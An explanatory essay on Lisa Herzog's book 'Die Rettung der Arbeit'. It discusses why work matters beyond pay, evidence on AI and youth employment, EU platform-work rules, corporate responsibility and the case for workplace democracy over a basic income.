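# Lisa Herzog's "Die Rettung der Arbeit" (2019): the case for saving and democratising work in the digital age

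## What is the book about, and why does Herzog think work is worth saving?

*Die Rettung der Arbeit. Ein politischer Aufruf* ("Saving Work: A Political Appeal") is a 2019 book for general readers by the German philosopher and economist Lisa Herzog. She argues that work is a social good as well as a source of income, that digital technology does not determine its future, and that the people who do the work should have far more say in how firms are run. The sociologist Lena Hipp (2020) notes in her review, *Erwerbsarbeit und Digitalisierung*, that Herzog combines the history of ideas since antiquity with findings from present-day social science.

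Herzog studied economics alongside philosophy because she wanted to understand markets, according to a profile by the journalist Jeannette Goddar (*Ade, monotone Arbeitswelt*, 2020). Her Oxford doctorate brought together Adam Smith and Hegel, and she drew on it for a 2014 book for general readers, which defended a liberalism that takes social justice seriously. Her habilitation, the second thesis that German universities traditionally expect of future professors, dealt with ethics in organisations. She was a professor in Munich when *Die Rettung der Arbeit* came out and moved to Groningen in October 2019. She still writes about the book's theme, and the University of Groningen lists a chapter called "Democratizing Work" among her 2025 publications.

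The book has six chapters. In the first, Herzog asks whether the digital future of work will be a dystopia or a utopia, and states her thesis. Chapter two covers the division of labour, and chapter three treats digital change as a political task. Chapter four is about risk, liability and responsibility, with the Volkswagen emissions scandal as one of its cases. Chapter five deals with hierarchy and democracy in firms, and the short last chapter discusses how work helps hold a society together.

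The book focuses on what Herzog calls the public world of work, meaning work in firms and public bodies. She writes less about housework, raising children, care within families and volunteering. She says this is a choice of emphasis and does not mean that she ranks one kind of work above another.

### What "saving" means

Herzog uses "saving work" to mean shaping the legal and social rules of work so that they fit people's dignity and rights and the good of society as a whole. She does not mean keeping every present job. She grants that machines have always taken over tasks and that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, could not stop them. She would also welcome shorter hours, and mentions a four-day week. Digital technologies, from online forms to machines that replace workers, bring changes known as the digital transformation. Herzog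 wants to prevent the companies now driving it from writing the rules by themselves.

Herzog argues against two groups. Some people regard work as a necessary evil and hope for its end. Others would do nothing, usually because they believe that politics has no power over technological change. Progressives were already divided over abolishing work in the nineteenth century, Herzog recalls. Some wanted to free people from work, while others wanted to free work itself from coercion, injustice and one-sided power. She sides with the second group.

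Herzog's case begins with the claim that people want to make things and shape the world around them. She thinks they would probably go on doing so even if machines did much more and society were organised quite differently. They also do it together, since nearly every worker builds on what others have done. Work therefore puts people in contact with others they would otherwise never meet, which is the point she cares about most. She accepts that some of these colleagues are people one would gladly never see again. Herzog told an interviewer in *Die Sozialität der Arbeit* (2019) that economists look mainly at income and another debate focuses on fulfilling work, while the workplace as a social space gets less attention.

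Some of these steps also cover unpaid work. The urge to shape the world applies to gardening or bringing up a child as much as to a job, and Herzog mentions shared childcare as work that brings people together. A reader could accept every step and still ask why *paid* work deserves saving, so Herzog also needs evidence about jobs in particular.

### Cashiers in Belgium, unemployed workers in Austria

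If work were mainly a means to money, this should be clearest in dull, low-status jobs, so Herzog relies on a study of supermarket cashiers by the Belgian sociologist Isabelle Ferreras. Sophie Pereira describes its design in Chronique féministe (2020). Between 1999 and 2004, Ferreras did about sixty in-depth interviews in three stores in French-speaking Belgium. She also observed the work on the shop floor, attended union meetings, questioned managers and worked at a till herself. Of the checkout staff, 98 per cent were women, 80 to 90 per cent had permanent part-time contracts, and almost all belonged to a union. Ferreras treated the checkout as a critical case because the work is so monotonous, and brings so little recognition or hope of promotion, that if people find meaning there, they should find it almost anywhere.

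The cashiers did find meaning in their work. To them, working meant being able to lead their own lives, belonging to a social fabric and being useful to society. They did not find the work itself interesting, which is a meaning people often attach to a job. They also judged what happened in the store as just or unjust. In the interview *Isabelle Ferreras on Workplace Democracy and the Firm as a Political Entity*, Ferreras gives Josh Gabert-Doyon everyday examples, such as who gets training, who gets promoted and who picks holiday dates first. Workers hold strong views on these decisions but have no part in them. Herzog adds that the cashiers did not want to give up their work even when they had financial alternatives, and that their complaints concerned particular conditions and the lack of a say. She concludes that the workplace belongs to a shared public world.

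Ferreras wrote that she had met no cashier whose relation to work was purely instrumental, with no expressive side. The French sociologist Dominique Méda (2009), in *Sur le livre d'Isabelle Ferreras*, admires the research but replies that people put meaning into everything they do, so finding it among cashiers does not show that the work really lets them express themselves. She cites a 2005 survey in which a third of Europeans called work just a way to earn money. Méda has a stake in the matter, since Ferreras counts her among the theorists who separate work too sharply from politics. The women in the sample were also fairly protected, with permanent contracts and a union, and anyone who found the job unbearable may have left before Ferreras arrived. The study makes it hard to maintain that only interesting jobs mean more than money to the people who hold them, but it gives less reason to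 extend the finding to workers on call for an app.

Hipp names a different study as the book's starting point, one about unemployment in Marienthal, a small industrial town south of Vienna whose only factory closed in 1930. Nathan Marcus recounts in *Austria* that 1,200 workers lost their jobs and almost three quarters of the population came to depend on government support. The Social Democratic leader Otto Bauer suggested investigating the town to settle a dispute on the left about whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary.

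Paul Lazarsfeld (1932), in *An unemployed village*, reported that the team spent three months gathering all the material it could find on living conditions in the village. According to the website Migrant Knowledge (2020), the team collected records on 478 families, the life histories of 62 people, time sheets for 80 and meal records for 40 families. The answer to Bauer's question was apathy. Oscar Oeser's English summary of the results reports that the researchers classified 23 per cent of families as unbroken, 69 per cent as resigned and 8 per cent as broken. People with whole days to fill read very few newspapers or books and hardly planned, and 88 of 100 men carried no watch. A main thesis of *Marienthal*, the book Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel wrote from the research, is that people who are unemployed for a long time stop using even the few opportunities they still have.

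But the town had lost its wages along with its work, and the figures cannot separate the effects of the two losses. A recent experiment in the same town provides slightly better evidence. Kasy and Lehner (2022), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated a pilot that began in October 2020 and offered every long-term unemployed resident a voluntary job tailored to them. Participants were randomly assigned to start earlier or later, which allowed a fair comparison. In a newer version of the paper, Kasy and Lehner (2025) report gains in economic and non-economic well-being, but none in physical health. By comparing participants with residents of other towns, they also found that people's sense of well-being, status and social inclusion had improved before their jobs began. That fits Herzog's view that a job brings more than its wage, but it does not separate the effect of work from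 that of pay, because the participants were also looking forward to a wage.

### Robinson Crusoe and the pay packet

Herzog also objects to how economists picture the worker. She says many of their models treat people as Robinson Crusoes, each living on an island and occasionally trading bananas for coconuts with the neighbours. Few of us would survive there for more than a few days. To her, modern work looks more like the crowded scenes in children's picture books, where countless people are busy at once and each can concentrate on one task because others do the rest.

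If people produce output this way, it is hard to say who produced which part. Herzog therefore rejects the belief that pay measures a person's contribution, and with it the idea that people with high incomes must have earned their position. In the interview she argues that the belief fails even within the standard economic model. In that model, an employer keeps hiring as long as one more worker adds at least the going wage. Each new worker adds less than the one before, but all get the same pay, so the wage settles at what the last one adds.

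In an invented example, the first worker in a workshop adds 100 euros of output a day, the second adds 80 and the third adds 60, and each earns the going wage of 60 euros. Together they produce 240 euros of output and earn 180 euros in wages, which leaves 60 euros for the employer. Each worker contributes 80 euros on average and takes home 60.

Herzog is right that the wage does not tell us what the three workers produced together, or what an average share would be. But a defender of the model can reply that the workers are interchangeable. The first added 100 only because she had the tools to herself, and if she left today, the other two would carry on and output would fall by 60. In that sense, each worker is paid what she adds. The figures also do not show that the employer has taken anything unfairly, since the remaining 60 euros may have to cover machines, rent and risk. And an example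 with three identical workers cannot explain why a surgeon earns more than a cashier.

Herzog turns from the model to actual labour markets for differences of that kind. Gender and family background affect pay, discrimination can push down migrants' wages, and people who find their first job in a boom may earn more for the rest of their lives. Talent is a matter of luck, and she thinks that even a strong will to work hard owes much to upbringing. She accepts that one person can do a job better than another in a practical sense, and objects only to treating the size of a salary as a sign of moral merit.

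### The goods of work other than money

Pay is also an incomplete measure of what people get out of their work. With the philosopher Anca Gheaus, Herzog had worked this out three years before the book. Gheaus and Herzog, in *The goods of work (other than money!)*, name four further goods:

- Excellence is the development of skills, and the things people achieve with them.
- Social contribution is doing something that society needs, as a lonely gravedigger does who may have none of the other goods.
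- Community is the experience of doing things together with people on relatively free and equal terms.
- Social recognition is the regard of others. A team of honest insurance brokers might lack it because their industry has a bad name, however useful and skilled their work.

The examples show that work can provide some of these goods without the others. Ferreras's cashiers, for instance, have a sense of usefulness and inclusion but little that would count as excellence.

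Gheaus and Herzog treat access to these goods as a question of justice because very many people want them as part of a good life and money cannot buy them. An employer can pay for clothes that get ruined on the job, but no payment makes up for decades without community or recognition. Most adults also spend so much time in paid work that they have few chances to find these goods elsewhere. They make three demands, each stronger than the last. Jobs should spare people the worst burdens, such as serious risks to health. Jobs should not destroy people's ability to realise the four goods, whether at work or outside it. And as long as most people lack the time to find the goods elsewhere, society should fairly distribute the chances of finding them at work.

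A libertarian would reply that a free labour market already does this, because anyone who values community can accept lower pay in a friendlier firm. Gheaus and Herzog answer that the worst-paid jobs are often the least attractive in other ways too, and that people with a family, a mortgage and ties to a town cannot easily move. A later critic, in *Good Work*, objects that their list puts contribution beside the other goods, even though most people want to work at all because they care about the good of others.

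### Would people need jobs for this?

The appeal to lack of time leaves the argument open to an objection that Kathi Weeks, a feminist theorist at Duke University, had already developed in *The problem with work* (2011). Weeks agrees that most people get their income and status from waged work, and that after the family it is often their most important source of company. She also agrees with Ferreras and Herzog that the workplace is political, with rulers and ruled. But she regards the central position of work as a social convention. Producing a society's wealth does not require nearly everyone to spend a lifetime in employment. If people find company and respect mainly in their jobs, that may be because society offers them so little of either elsewhere.

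Weeks accepts that people may take pleasure in using their energies and does not claim that work is worthless, but she insists that there are "other ways to organize and distribute that activity". She therefore wants not only better jobs but also less work, and the time and money for a life outside it. In a 2021 interview with Álvaro Briales, *Entrevista con Kathi Weeks, autora de El problema del trabajo*, she adds that work fails most people even on its own terms, because there are too few jobs, the pay is too low, or the hours leave no time to live.

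The objection weakens the evidence from both Marienthal and the cashiers. Marienthal's workers lost their jobs in a society that had built daily life around the factory, so their apathy may reflect how little else there was. The cashiers valued, in part, the autonomy that comes with having a job, but some of that autonomy presumably comes from having their own money, which a basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no duty to work) could also provide.

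Herzog's best reply starts by conceding a good deal of this. She and Gheaus write that much shorter hours, and even more so a basic income, would weaken the case for distributing these goods through jobs but not eliminate it. Some jobs would still offer better chances of excellence than others, and enjoyable, respected positions might be scarce in the voluntary sector too, so it would still matter who got them. In the book, Herzog also argues that large, complex societies will still need firms and public offices. The rules under which people work there will remain a question of justice, however much free time everyone else has.

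This is a strong reason to improve jobs for as long as societies depend on them, but a much weaker reason to want paid work to keep its present place in people's lives. To defend that place, Herzog has to rely on her claim that work brings together people who would otherwise never meet. Gheaus and Herzog admit that hobbies and civic groups also offer community, but people mostly choose these themselves and tend to choose company like their own. The examples of the cashiers and the families of Marienthal can't settle whether anything other than a job could mix people as thoroughly, since all of them lived in societies where a job was the usual way into social life.

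## Does technology decide the future of work, or do people?

Herzog makes two claims about the future of work, and they need different kinds of support. She forecasts that demand for human work will not vanish, contrary to the end-of-work thesis that machines will make most paid human work unnecessary. She also claims that laws and institutions determine what work becomes. This contradicts technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own laws and that politics can only adapt to it. Either claim could be true without the other. Demand for labour might stay high while most jobs consisted of badly paid errands assigned through an app. If demand collapsed, parliaments would still have to decide who owns the machines and who receives the income from them.

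### Rifkin, the Luddites and the forty per cent

Herzog argues mainly against the American writer Jeremy Rifkin's forecast. In *The End of Work* (1995), as she sums it up, he predicted that robots and algorithms would completely take over traditional work and that nobody could do much about it. Good work would survive, if at all, in the "third sector" of civic organisations. Herzog responds in her opening chapter, available online from the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education. Such predictions are much older than Rifkin, she writes, and so far none has come true. Machines did replace certain jobs, as the Luddites feared, but paid work survived because other jobs appeared.

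Herzog also explains where the new jobs came from. For thousands of years people have stored their knowledge of how to do a task in tools and machines. The machines don't do quite what people want, so someone has to look after them, and further jobs arise in entirely new fields. She sees no reason why cleverer robots should end this process.

In the same chapter, Herzog mentions forecasts that well over forty per cent of existing occupations will disappear, and not only low-skilled ones. She does not say there who made them, and she complains that the public debate gets stuck on single figures. The number most probably comes from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford, who estimated in 2013 that 47 per cent of American employees worked in occupations at high risk of computerisation. If so, its meaning has changed, because Frey and Osborne counted jobs, not occupations, and asked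 what computers could technically take over within perhaps a decade or two. They did not estimate how many jobs would actually disappear, which also depends on wages, the law and whether customers accept a machine.

### Employment since ChatGPT

The most detailed test of the forecast so far comes from the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll provider ADP to follow the same client firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how far language models could take over their tasks. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, total employment in these firms rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent even in the most exposed group.

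Among 22- to 25-year-olds, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 19 per cent fewer young employees than if they had kept pace with the others (89 instead of 110 for every 100 at the start). Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the declines occurred mainly where AI does people's tasks for them instead of helping them.

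Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not say that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they take education into account, exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller difference. But the gap grew from 15 to 19 per cent between July 2025 and June 2026, long after interest rates had peaked, so high rates are not a convincing explanation on their own. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economic research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain.

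France shows much the same pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 post for the Banque de France by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that permanent hires of young people have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts are ending too, and firms that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment. The study covers more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026), and Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss for people aged 21 to 29 at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

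The Canadian figures fit less well. Employment there grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed an occupation was likely to be to AI. It grew more slowly among younger employees, but also among less educated ones. Since AI is good at textbook knowledge, it is hard to see why it would affect the less educated in particular. Something other than AI may be slowing employment growth in both groups.

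None of this supports Rifkin, but it is less reassuring for Herzog than the totals alone. She values work above all for the contact with other people, and a 23-year-old whom nobody hires misses that contact even if firms keep all their existing staff.

### Are past recoveries a guide?

The French Treasury (DG Trésor) shares Herzog's reading of history. According to its *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), new jobs made up for those that disappeared in earlier technological revolutions, while the content of occupations changed profoundly. The Treasury adds that empirical studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms still make only modest use of it. Genre and Parpais report that some 7,000 French firms surveyed in early 2026 expected AI to have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three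 years.

In the past, displaced workers found new jobs because machines took over some tasks while people remained better at others. The historical record supports Herzog's forecast only if this still happens. In a 2018 essay for Die Zeit, Herzog wrote that engineers were far better at building AI for specific tasks than at copying broad human intelligence. Robots lacked the fine touch needed to unlock a door, and switching between activities, which people do without noticing, was even harder for them. She was answering the fear that robots might one day enslave us, but her confidence that people will find new tasks relies on similar limits.

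Some of those limits have since moved. *Fostering AI resilience in the EU labour market* (2026) points out that generative AI, unlike earlier automation, extends to non-routine cognitive tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite 2025 research in which AI systems matched or beat professionals nearly half the time on a set of economically valuable tasks. If software can also learn the new tasks, including looking after other software, those tasks no longer necessarily create jobs for people.

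Butollo, in *Das knappe Gut Arbeit* ("The Scarce Good of Work"), expects the opposite problem, arguing that automation itself keeps creating more work and that an era of labour shortage is beginning. Employers already complain that they cannot fill vacancies, and the care sector is close to collapse. But a shortage of carers does little to help a young programmer who cannot find a first job, unless she is able and willing to retrain.

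So far Herzog has been right about total employment. Work has always recovered before, but that is a weak reason to expect it to recover for decades to come, because machines are now taking on a wider range of tasks than any before them. Her forecast is also modest, since it would still be true in a society where people could find work only at wages that hardly anyone could live on.

### If the forecast failed

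Much of Herzog's political claim would still hold if demand for labour collapsed. Her essay in Die Zeit compares a family in the Ecuadorian Andes with nineteenth-century weavers. The family owns a few computer-controlled weaving and embroidery machines, which run by themselves while the parents and older children draw new patterns and check the quality. The weavers depended on firms that supplied the material and machines and dictated quantities and prices, and they had no legal protection and hardly any other way to make a living. Automatic machines made the family's work easier, but Herzog attributes the difference to property and power. Aristotle had imagined that if shuttles wove by themselves, nobody would need slaves. Herzog replies that people who did not own the shuttles would still have to find an income, an argument that matters more the fewer workers the owners need.

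If paid work largely disappeared, workers would lose their bargaining power. Herzog notes in the same essay that people who work have a right to strike, while superfluous people easily become invisible. She credits workers' associations and unions with limits on working hours, safety rules, the welfare state and codetermination, the right of German employees to take part in company decisions. They won these partly because employers needed workers. A society with little paid work could still decide how to share its wealth, but employees could no longer force that decision by striking. Herzog's political programme therefore depends more on her forecast that paid work will continue than her argument against determinism does.

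Politics can also affect demand for human work. Herzog wants care by people, rather than robots, to remain the standard. A society that insisted on this and paid for it would maintain that demand however good the robots became.

### Who decides if politics does not?

Herzog argues that if parliaments and civil society do not shape digital change, others will, at present mainly the large internet companies. According to Goddar, one of her last acts at the Technical University of Munich was to email its president to protest that the university was setting up an institute for the ethics of AI with 6.5 million euros from Facebook.

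Herzog would worry less about corporate control if the companies' gains reached everyone, but she calls the theory that wealth trickles down a chimera. Digital firms can have their headquarters anywhere, so it isn't clear which society would benefit. Leaks such as the Paradise Papers have also shown how regularly these firms keep their profits away from the tax authorities. A defender of markets could point out that real wages rose in earlier waves of innovation. Herzog can accept this, since on her account workers had to organise to get much of what they gained.

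Herzog also finds it odd that the people who call the change uncontrollable are so keen to stay in control. In political and business circles, she has suggested giving employees more control over work processes, because they can often judge best how to use new digital tools. She has met with irritation and icy silence. The two attitudes are less inconsistent than she thinks, since a manager can believe that nobody will stop AI and also that managers should decide how their firm introduces it. But that manager still accepts that there is something to decide, which contradicts strict determinism.

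Herzog also told an interviewer in 2019 that talk of inevitability weakens those who would be willing to join forces and do something. In the book she says it makes populists more tempting, because they at least promise to act. She thinks fear of the coming upheavals is probably one of the deeper reasons many Western societies have become more open to populism. In her view, the Brexit campaigners' slogan about taking back control was not wrong as far as the global economy is concerned, but she wants democratic control over business, without the nationalism and the agitation against migrants.

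Herzog offers this as a conjecture. The literary scholar Albrecht Koschorke, who replied to her essay in Die Zeit, thinks instead that people radicalise because changes in the world of work make them feel worthless. He argues that factory production did this to people who worked with their bodies and drove many of them towards National Socialism, and that factory closures have the same effect now. If Koschorke is right, politicians will win few voters back by talking more confidently about shaping the future, unless they can also prevent the losses or make up for them.

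### Are states too small to set the rules?

Koschorke calls it an illusion that states can still steer these processes on their own. Governments face economic forces that cross borders, and he expects growing anger from voters who fear becoming superfluous and therefore want to withdraw from international ties. He also asks whom Herzog means by the "we" she expects to shape the digital world. The sociologist Müller-Jentsch (2019), in *Vergangenheit und Zukunft abhängiger Arbeit im Kontext kapitalistischer Dynamik und Entfaltung*, credits her with dispelling the myth of determinism, but also finds it unclear who is supposed to win back what from whom.

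A firm that gives up close surveillance of its staff may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that forbids such surveillance may see firms move elsewhere. To deal with competition between firms, Herzog draws on ordoliberalism, a German tradition in which the state sets strict rules for the market but does not run the economy. If a rule binds every competitor, a firm no longer loses business by treating its staff decently. For competition between states, she turns to the European Union. Hipp reports that Herzog points to its 500 million inhabitants, most of them consumers with money to spend. (Without Britain there are now about 450 million.) No large company would willingly give up such a market, so the EU can set conditions for access.

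The EU's directive on platform work is a good test because it covers some of the workers Herzog worries about most. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. Where the facts suggest that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them, and a human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. The rules cover work done in the EU, wherever the platform is based.

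This supports Herzog's reply, at least for drivers and couriers. A courier has to be in Hamburg to deliver a pizza there, so a platform that wants the business has to accept the rules. But a platform can move online piecework to people outside the EU, where the directive does not protect them. In a 2021 interview, SocietyByte's *Digital and democratic*, Herzog describes a pessimistic future in which some people do bad work for a pittance, for instance as "clickworkers" on online platforms, while others live off their patents on robots. Competition between member states also remains, since each state decides in detail which facts count as direction and control. And the deadline for national law came five years after the Commission proposed the directive in December 2021.

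Hipp writes that Herzog wants to use the productivity gains from digital technology at least to help pay for social security. But a large market helps even less with taxes, because EU tax rules generally need the consent of every member state, so one country that profits from low taxes can block them. National governments can still do plenty alone. Herzog argues that the more turbulent the labour market becomes, the more solid public services have to be, so that people who lose a job do not also lose their health insurance, or their children's school place because the family can no longer afford the flat. On Hipp's account, schools and universities would also have to open to people of all ages.

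### Who is responsible when something goes wrong?

Rules achieve little if nobody can be held to them, so the book's fourth chapter deals with responsibility. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that it had equipped millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and kept the exhaust within the limits only during them. Herzog sees the case as an example of how responsibility blurs when many people each contribute a part. Too often, she writes, people with little power are punished while the powerful go free, which is incompatible with equal rights in a democracy.

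Company law adds to the problem. In a modern corporation, liability and personal responsibility are often separate, and the owners do not run the firm. Profits stay private while the public bears part of the costs. According to Hipp, Herzog expects digital technology to make this worse.

Automated hiring shows how digital systems can obscure responsibility. Suppose a program invites even fewer women and members of minorities to interviews than human recruiters did. The programmers can say that they used the available data, the firm that it bought the program to make hiring more objective, and the recruiter that she relied on the result. People also tend to think such systems are more objective than they are, so they may not look for mistakes. Herzog sees an opportunity in the records that digital systems leave, because investigators can often use them to reconstruct who decided what. But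 a good deal depends on who may read these records. If only managers can, it will be easier for them to check up on their staff, but not for staff to check up on them.

The chapter also covers on-call and platform work, which raise a different issue. It is clear who is responsible here, because the firm openly passes its business risk on to the workers. If rain keeps customers away, a café has to pay its permanent staff anyway, but it doesn't have to call in waiters it hires by the hour. Software makes this easier by predicting quite precisely how many people a firm will need. These workers need labour law, rather than better records, to limit how much risk an employer can pass on, for instance by guaranteeing a minimum number of paid hours.

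Herzog puts some of her hopes in whistleblowers to reveal hidden wrongdoing such as Volkswagen's. When many people share the work, outsiders can hardly see what is going on, and often only someone inside can expose an abuse. Müller-Jentsch notes that she calls such people "heroes of our time". But employees who report their own firm risk their jobs, and Herzog stresses how hard it can be to find another employer who needs the same skills. Many will therefore keep quiet, and the abuses they know about will continue.

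## Why does Herzog prefer workplace democracy to a basic income?

Herzog is sceptical of an unconditional basic income, mainly because money can help people leave a bad job but gives them no influence over the job itself. A basic income would still make it less dangerous to report an employer or argue with one. Workers who lost their jobs for doing so would have something to live on, and no government office could insist that they take the next job on offer.

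Social scientists call these two options exit and voice, after a 1970 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. An employee who dislikes the new shift plan can look for another employer (exit) or try to get the plan changed (voice). According to Hipp, Herzog rejects a basic income mainly because people have unequal say in how work is organised.

### What a monthly payment leaves undone

In her 2019 interview, Herzog says that a basic income supports people without bringing them into the world of work. On its own, it also doesn't give them a real chance to retrain. If a program takes over the tasks of a fifty-year-old bookkeeper, a monthly payment helps her with the rent, but she still needs a course that will accept her and an employer who will hire her afterwards. The book opens with a bleak future in which people who have lost their jobs supplement a meagre unconditional basic income with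 donated food.

Hipp reports two further objections. It is unclear how an equal payment would be fair to people who need more support, and what would happen if prices and rents rose. In a city with too few flats, landlords can charge more if they know that every tenant has more to spend.

Neither objection is decisive. The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, probably the best-known defender of a basic income, wants other benefits to be paid on top of it, so a disabled person could still receive a supplement. The effect on rents depends partly on how the state raises the money. If better-off tenants pay back in taxes what they receive, total spending on housing may not rise much, although poorer tenants would still have more money to compete for the same cheap flats.

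Herzog also asks whether a state could afford a basic income. She sees nothing wrong in principle with attaching conditions to some benefits and paying more to those who meet them. But she agrees with supporters of a basic income that the present welfare state focuses too much on discipline. It seems to her that only people near the bottom have their behaviour checked, because people assume that those near the top have earned their position. German policy has since moved further from her view. A commentary in DIW Wochenbericht (2025) reports that the leaders of the governing coalition agreed to raise the benefit cut for a recipient's first failure to cooperate from 10 to 30 per cent.

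Herzog would accept a basic income only as one part of a much wider package. She calls for public services, and for schools and universities open to all ages, which would have to provide what money can't. The idea, Hipp explains, is that people can experience a break in their working lives as an opportunity as well as a threat if further education leads them back into the labour market. Müller-Jentsch adds that Herzog wants to strengthen the social networks that support people in difficulty.

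### Does a way out give people a say?

Defenders of a basic income can reply that Herzog separates exit from voice too sharply. Van Parijs argues that people who receive money without a duty to work can turn down bad jobs, and that because they keep the money when they work, they can also accept worthwhile jobs that pay little. According to Kontrast.at, the political scientist Barbara Prainsack expects job seekers to bargain from a stronger position, which would improve working conditions for everyone.

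In *Welfare for the 21st century* (Economics for Inclusive Prosperity, 2026), Kasy and Lehner, who evaluated the job guarantee in Marienthal, describe how workers gain influence when they could afford to quit, even if they stay. A café owner who knows that a waitress could leave has a reason to listen to her. Benefits that depend on having a job, or on being willing to take one, have the opposite effect, because a worker who loses her job then risks losing the benefit too.

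A basic income might not increase workers' bargaining power, as an invented example shows. A cook is worth 3,000 euros a month to a restaurant and would have 1,000 euros a month to live on without the job. If she and the owner split the gain from working together equally, she earns 2,000 euros, which is 1,000 more than she would have without the job. If everyone then receives a basic income of 500 euros a month, she would have 1,500 euros without the job and 2,500 with it. The job still makes her 1,000 euros better off, so her wage stays at 2,000.

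The payment does help her if money matters more to people who have little of it. Losing 1,000 euros a month is frightening when only 1,000 remain and somewhat less frightening when 1,500 remain, so she can hold out longer. Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues (2025) use a model of this kind in *Basic income and labor supply* to show that a small basic income can strengthen workers' position, but that when it is already large, part of any further increase may go to employers.

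Herzog's second answer is that a lack of money is only one of the things that keep people in their jobs. Even with a basic income, a specialist nurse in a small town might have only one hospital to work in and children at the local school. Herzog points out that employers often know such people won't leave quickly. The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, whose book on the power of employers Müller-Jentsch reviews together with Herzog's, adds that leaving helps little when conditions elsewhere are much the same.

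Management can also learn only so much from resignations. If five people leave, something is clearly wrong, but it could be the shifts, the pay or the foreman. The staff who remain may know the cause and still be unable to change it. A credible option to leave makes it safer for them to speak up, but it does not oblige management to act on what they say.

### What happened in the German pilot

A German experiment provides some evidence on whether people with a basic income would leave their jobs. Mein Grundeinkommen ("My Basic Income") organised it with researchers from several institutions. According to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, some 140,000 private donors paid for it. More than two million people applied. The researchers restricted the study to people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone and had between 1,100 and 2,600 euros a month after tax. They sorted suitable applicants into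 groups of 32 similar people and drew two from each group by lot, plus one extra person overall. From 2021, these 107 people received 1,200 euros a month for three years, with no conditions except filling in surveys. Another 1,580 served as the comparison group.

Recipients did not give up work. Bernhard and colleagues can rule out an effect on employment of more than about five percentage points in either direction. Recipients reported working 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share in training or education rose by about three percentage points, but both differences could be due to chance. The result may not hold everywhere. In an American experiment they cite, labour market participation fell by 3.9 percentage points.

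The accounts of job changes conflict. In *People work better when they're not driven by fear*, the organisers of Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen report that significantly more recipients changed jobs, mostly in the first 18 months, and that significantly more enrolled at university. Bernhard and colleagues also expected more job changes but did not find them in the social security records. Averaged over the three years, 21 per cent of recipients were working for a new employer, compared with 25 per cent of non-recipients, a difference that could be due to chance. A survey might count a new post in the same firm as a job change, while the records include only changes of employer. Because the records come from employers and do not depend on memory, they are the better guide to how many people left their employer.

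Recipients also sent out fewer job applications, about one every six months compared with one and a half in the other group. When asked how large a pay cut they would tolerate before quitting, recipients said 10.6 per cent on average and the others said 10.8 per cent. If the money had made quitting a much more serious option, recipients should have been willing to leave over a clearly smaller cut. This is only weak evidence against the idea that a basic income makes the threat to quit credible, because people who know the money will stop after three years have good reason to keep a permanent job.

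Bohmann, Fiedler and colleagues (2025), in *Cash Transfers, Mental Health and Agency*, report that recipients had better mental health, felt more autonomous and spent 1.3 hours more a week with friends. The benefits for mental health and well-being had hardly faded 18 months after the last payment. Satisfaction with work did not rise on average over the three years, but it did in the second half. Recipients may by then have negotiated better conditions, as Van Parijs would hope, or they may have worried less. The researchers compared hours, pay and satisfaction, which do not show whether anyone gained influence at work.

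The pilot is therefore most useful as evidence against the fear that people would stop working, which is not one of Herzog's main objections. It cannot show what would happen to rents, because paying 107 people in a country of more than 80 million is not enough to affect prices. The researchers also left out people on long-term unemployment benefits, because the authorities would have deducted the payments from their benefits, so the pilot provides little evidence about the people Herzog most wants to bring back into work.

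For the long-term unemployed, Marienthal is the better comparison. Almost everyone offered a guaranteed job there took it, at a net public cost of about 220 euros per participant a month. Kasy worked on both experiments, and in the brief for Economics for Inclusive Prosperity he and Lehner conclude that the two policies suit different people. Cash provides security and autonomy, but alone it doesn't give someone who has been out of work for years a structured day or a place among colleagues. This supports Herzog's objection that a basic income doesn't integrate people, as well as her opponents' view that the state could do both.

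### The cost of asking everyone

Herzog would rather give workers a voice directly. The usual objection is that a firm would get nothing done if it had to consult everybody. To answer it, she draws on the British economist Ronald Coase, who asked in 1937 why firms exist at all if markets coordinate people so well. He argued that using a market has costs. A publisher who hired a new editor for every chapter would spend much of the day finding people, haggling over fees and checking contracts. It is cheaper to employ one editor and tell her what to do next. As Jacob (2016) explains, an employment contract leaves the details open and sets the limits within which the firm may give instructions.

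The same reasoning can justify hierarchy inside the firm, since one manager can decide faster than 200 people can. Herzog argues that this justification is weakening because digital media make it much cheaper to involve people in decisions. Suppose a firm has 200 workers who each cost 30 euros an hour. A one-hour meeting of the whole staff costs 6,000 euros in working time, while a five-minute online vote costs 500, so the firm could hold a vote every month for a year for the cost of one meeting.

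The vote is this cheap only if workers spend no time considering the proposal beforehand. If each worker spends another 25 minutes reading it, the cost rises to 3,000 euros, and a proper discussion would cost more. Herzog acknowledges in her interview with SocietyByte that participation takes time and effort at first, and that no firm can change from a traditional hierarchy to a participatory organisation within four weeks. She also doesn't expect hierarchies to disappear altogether.

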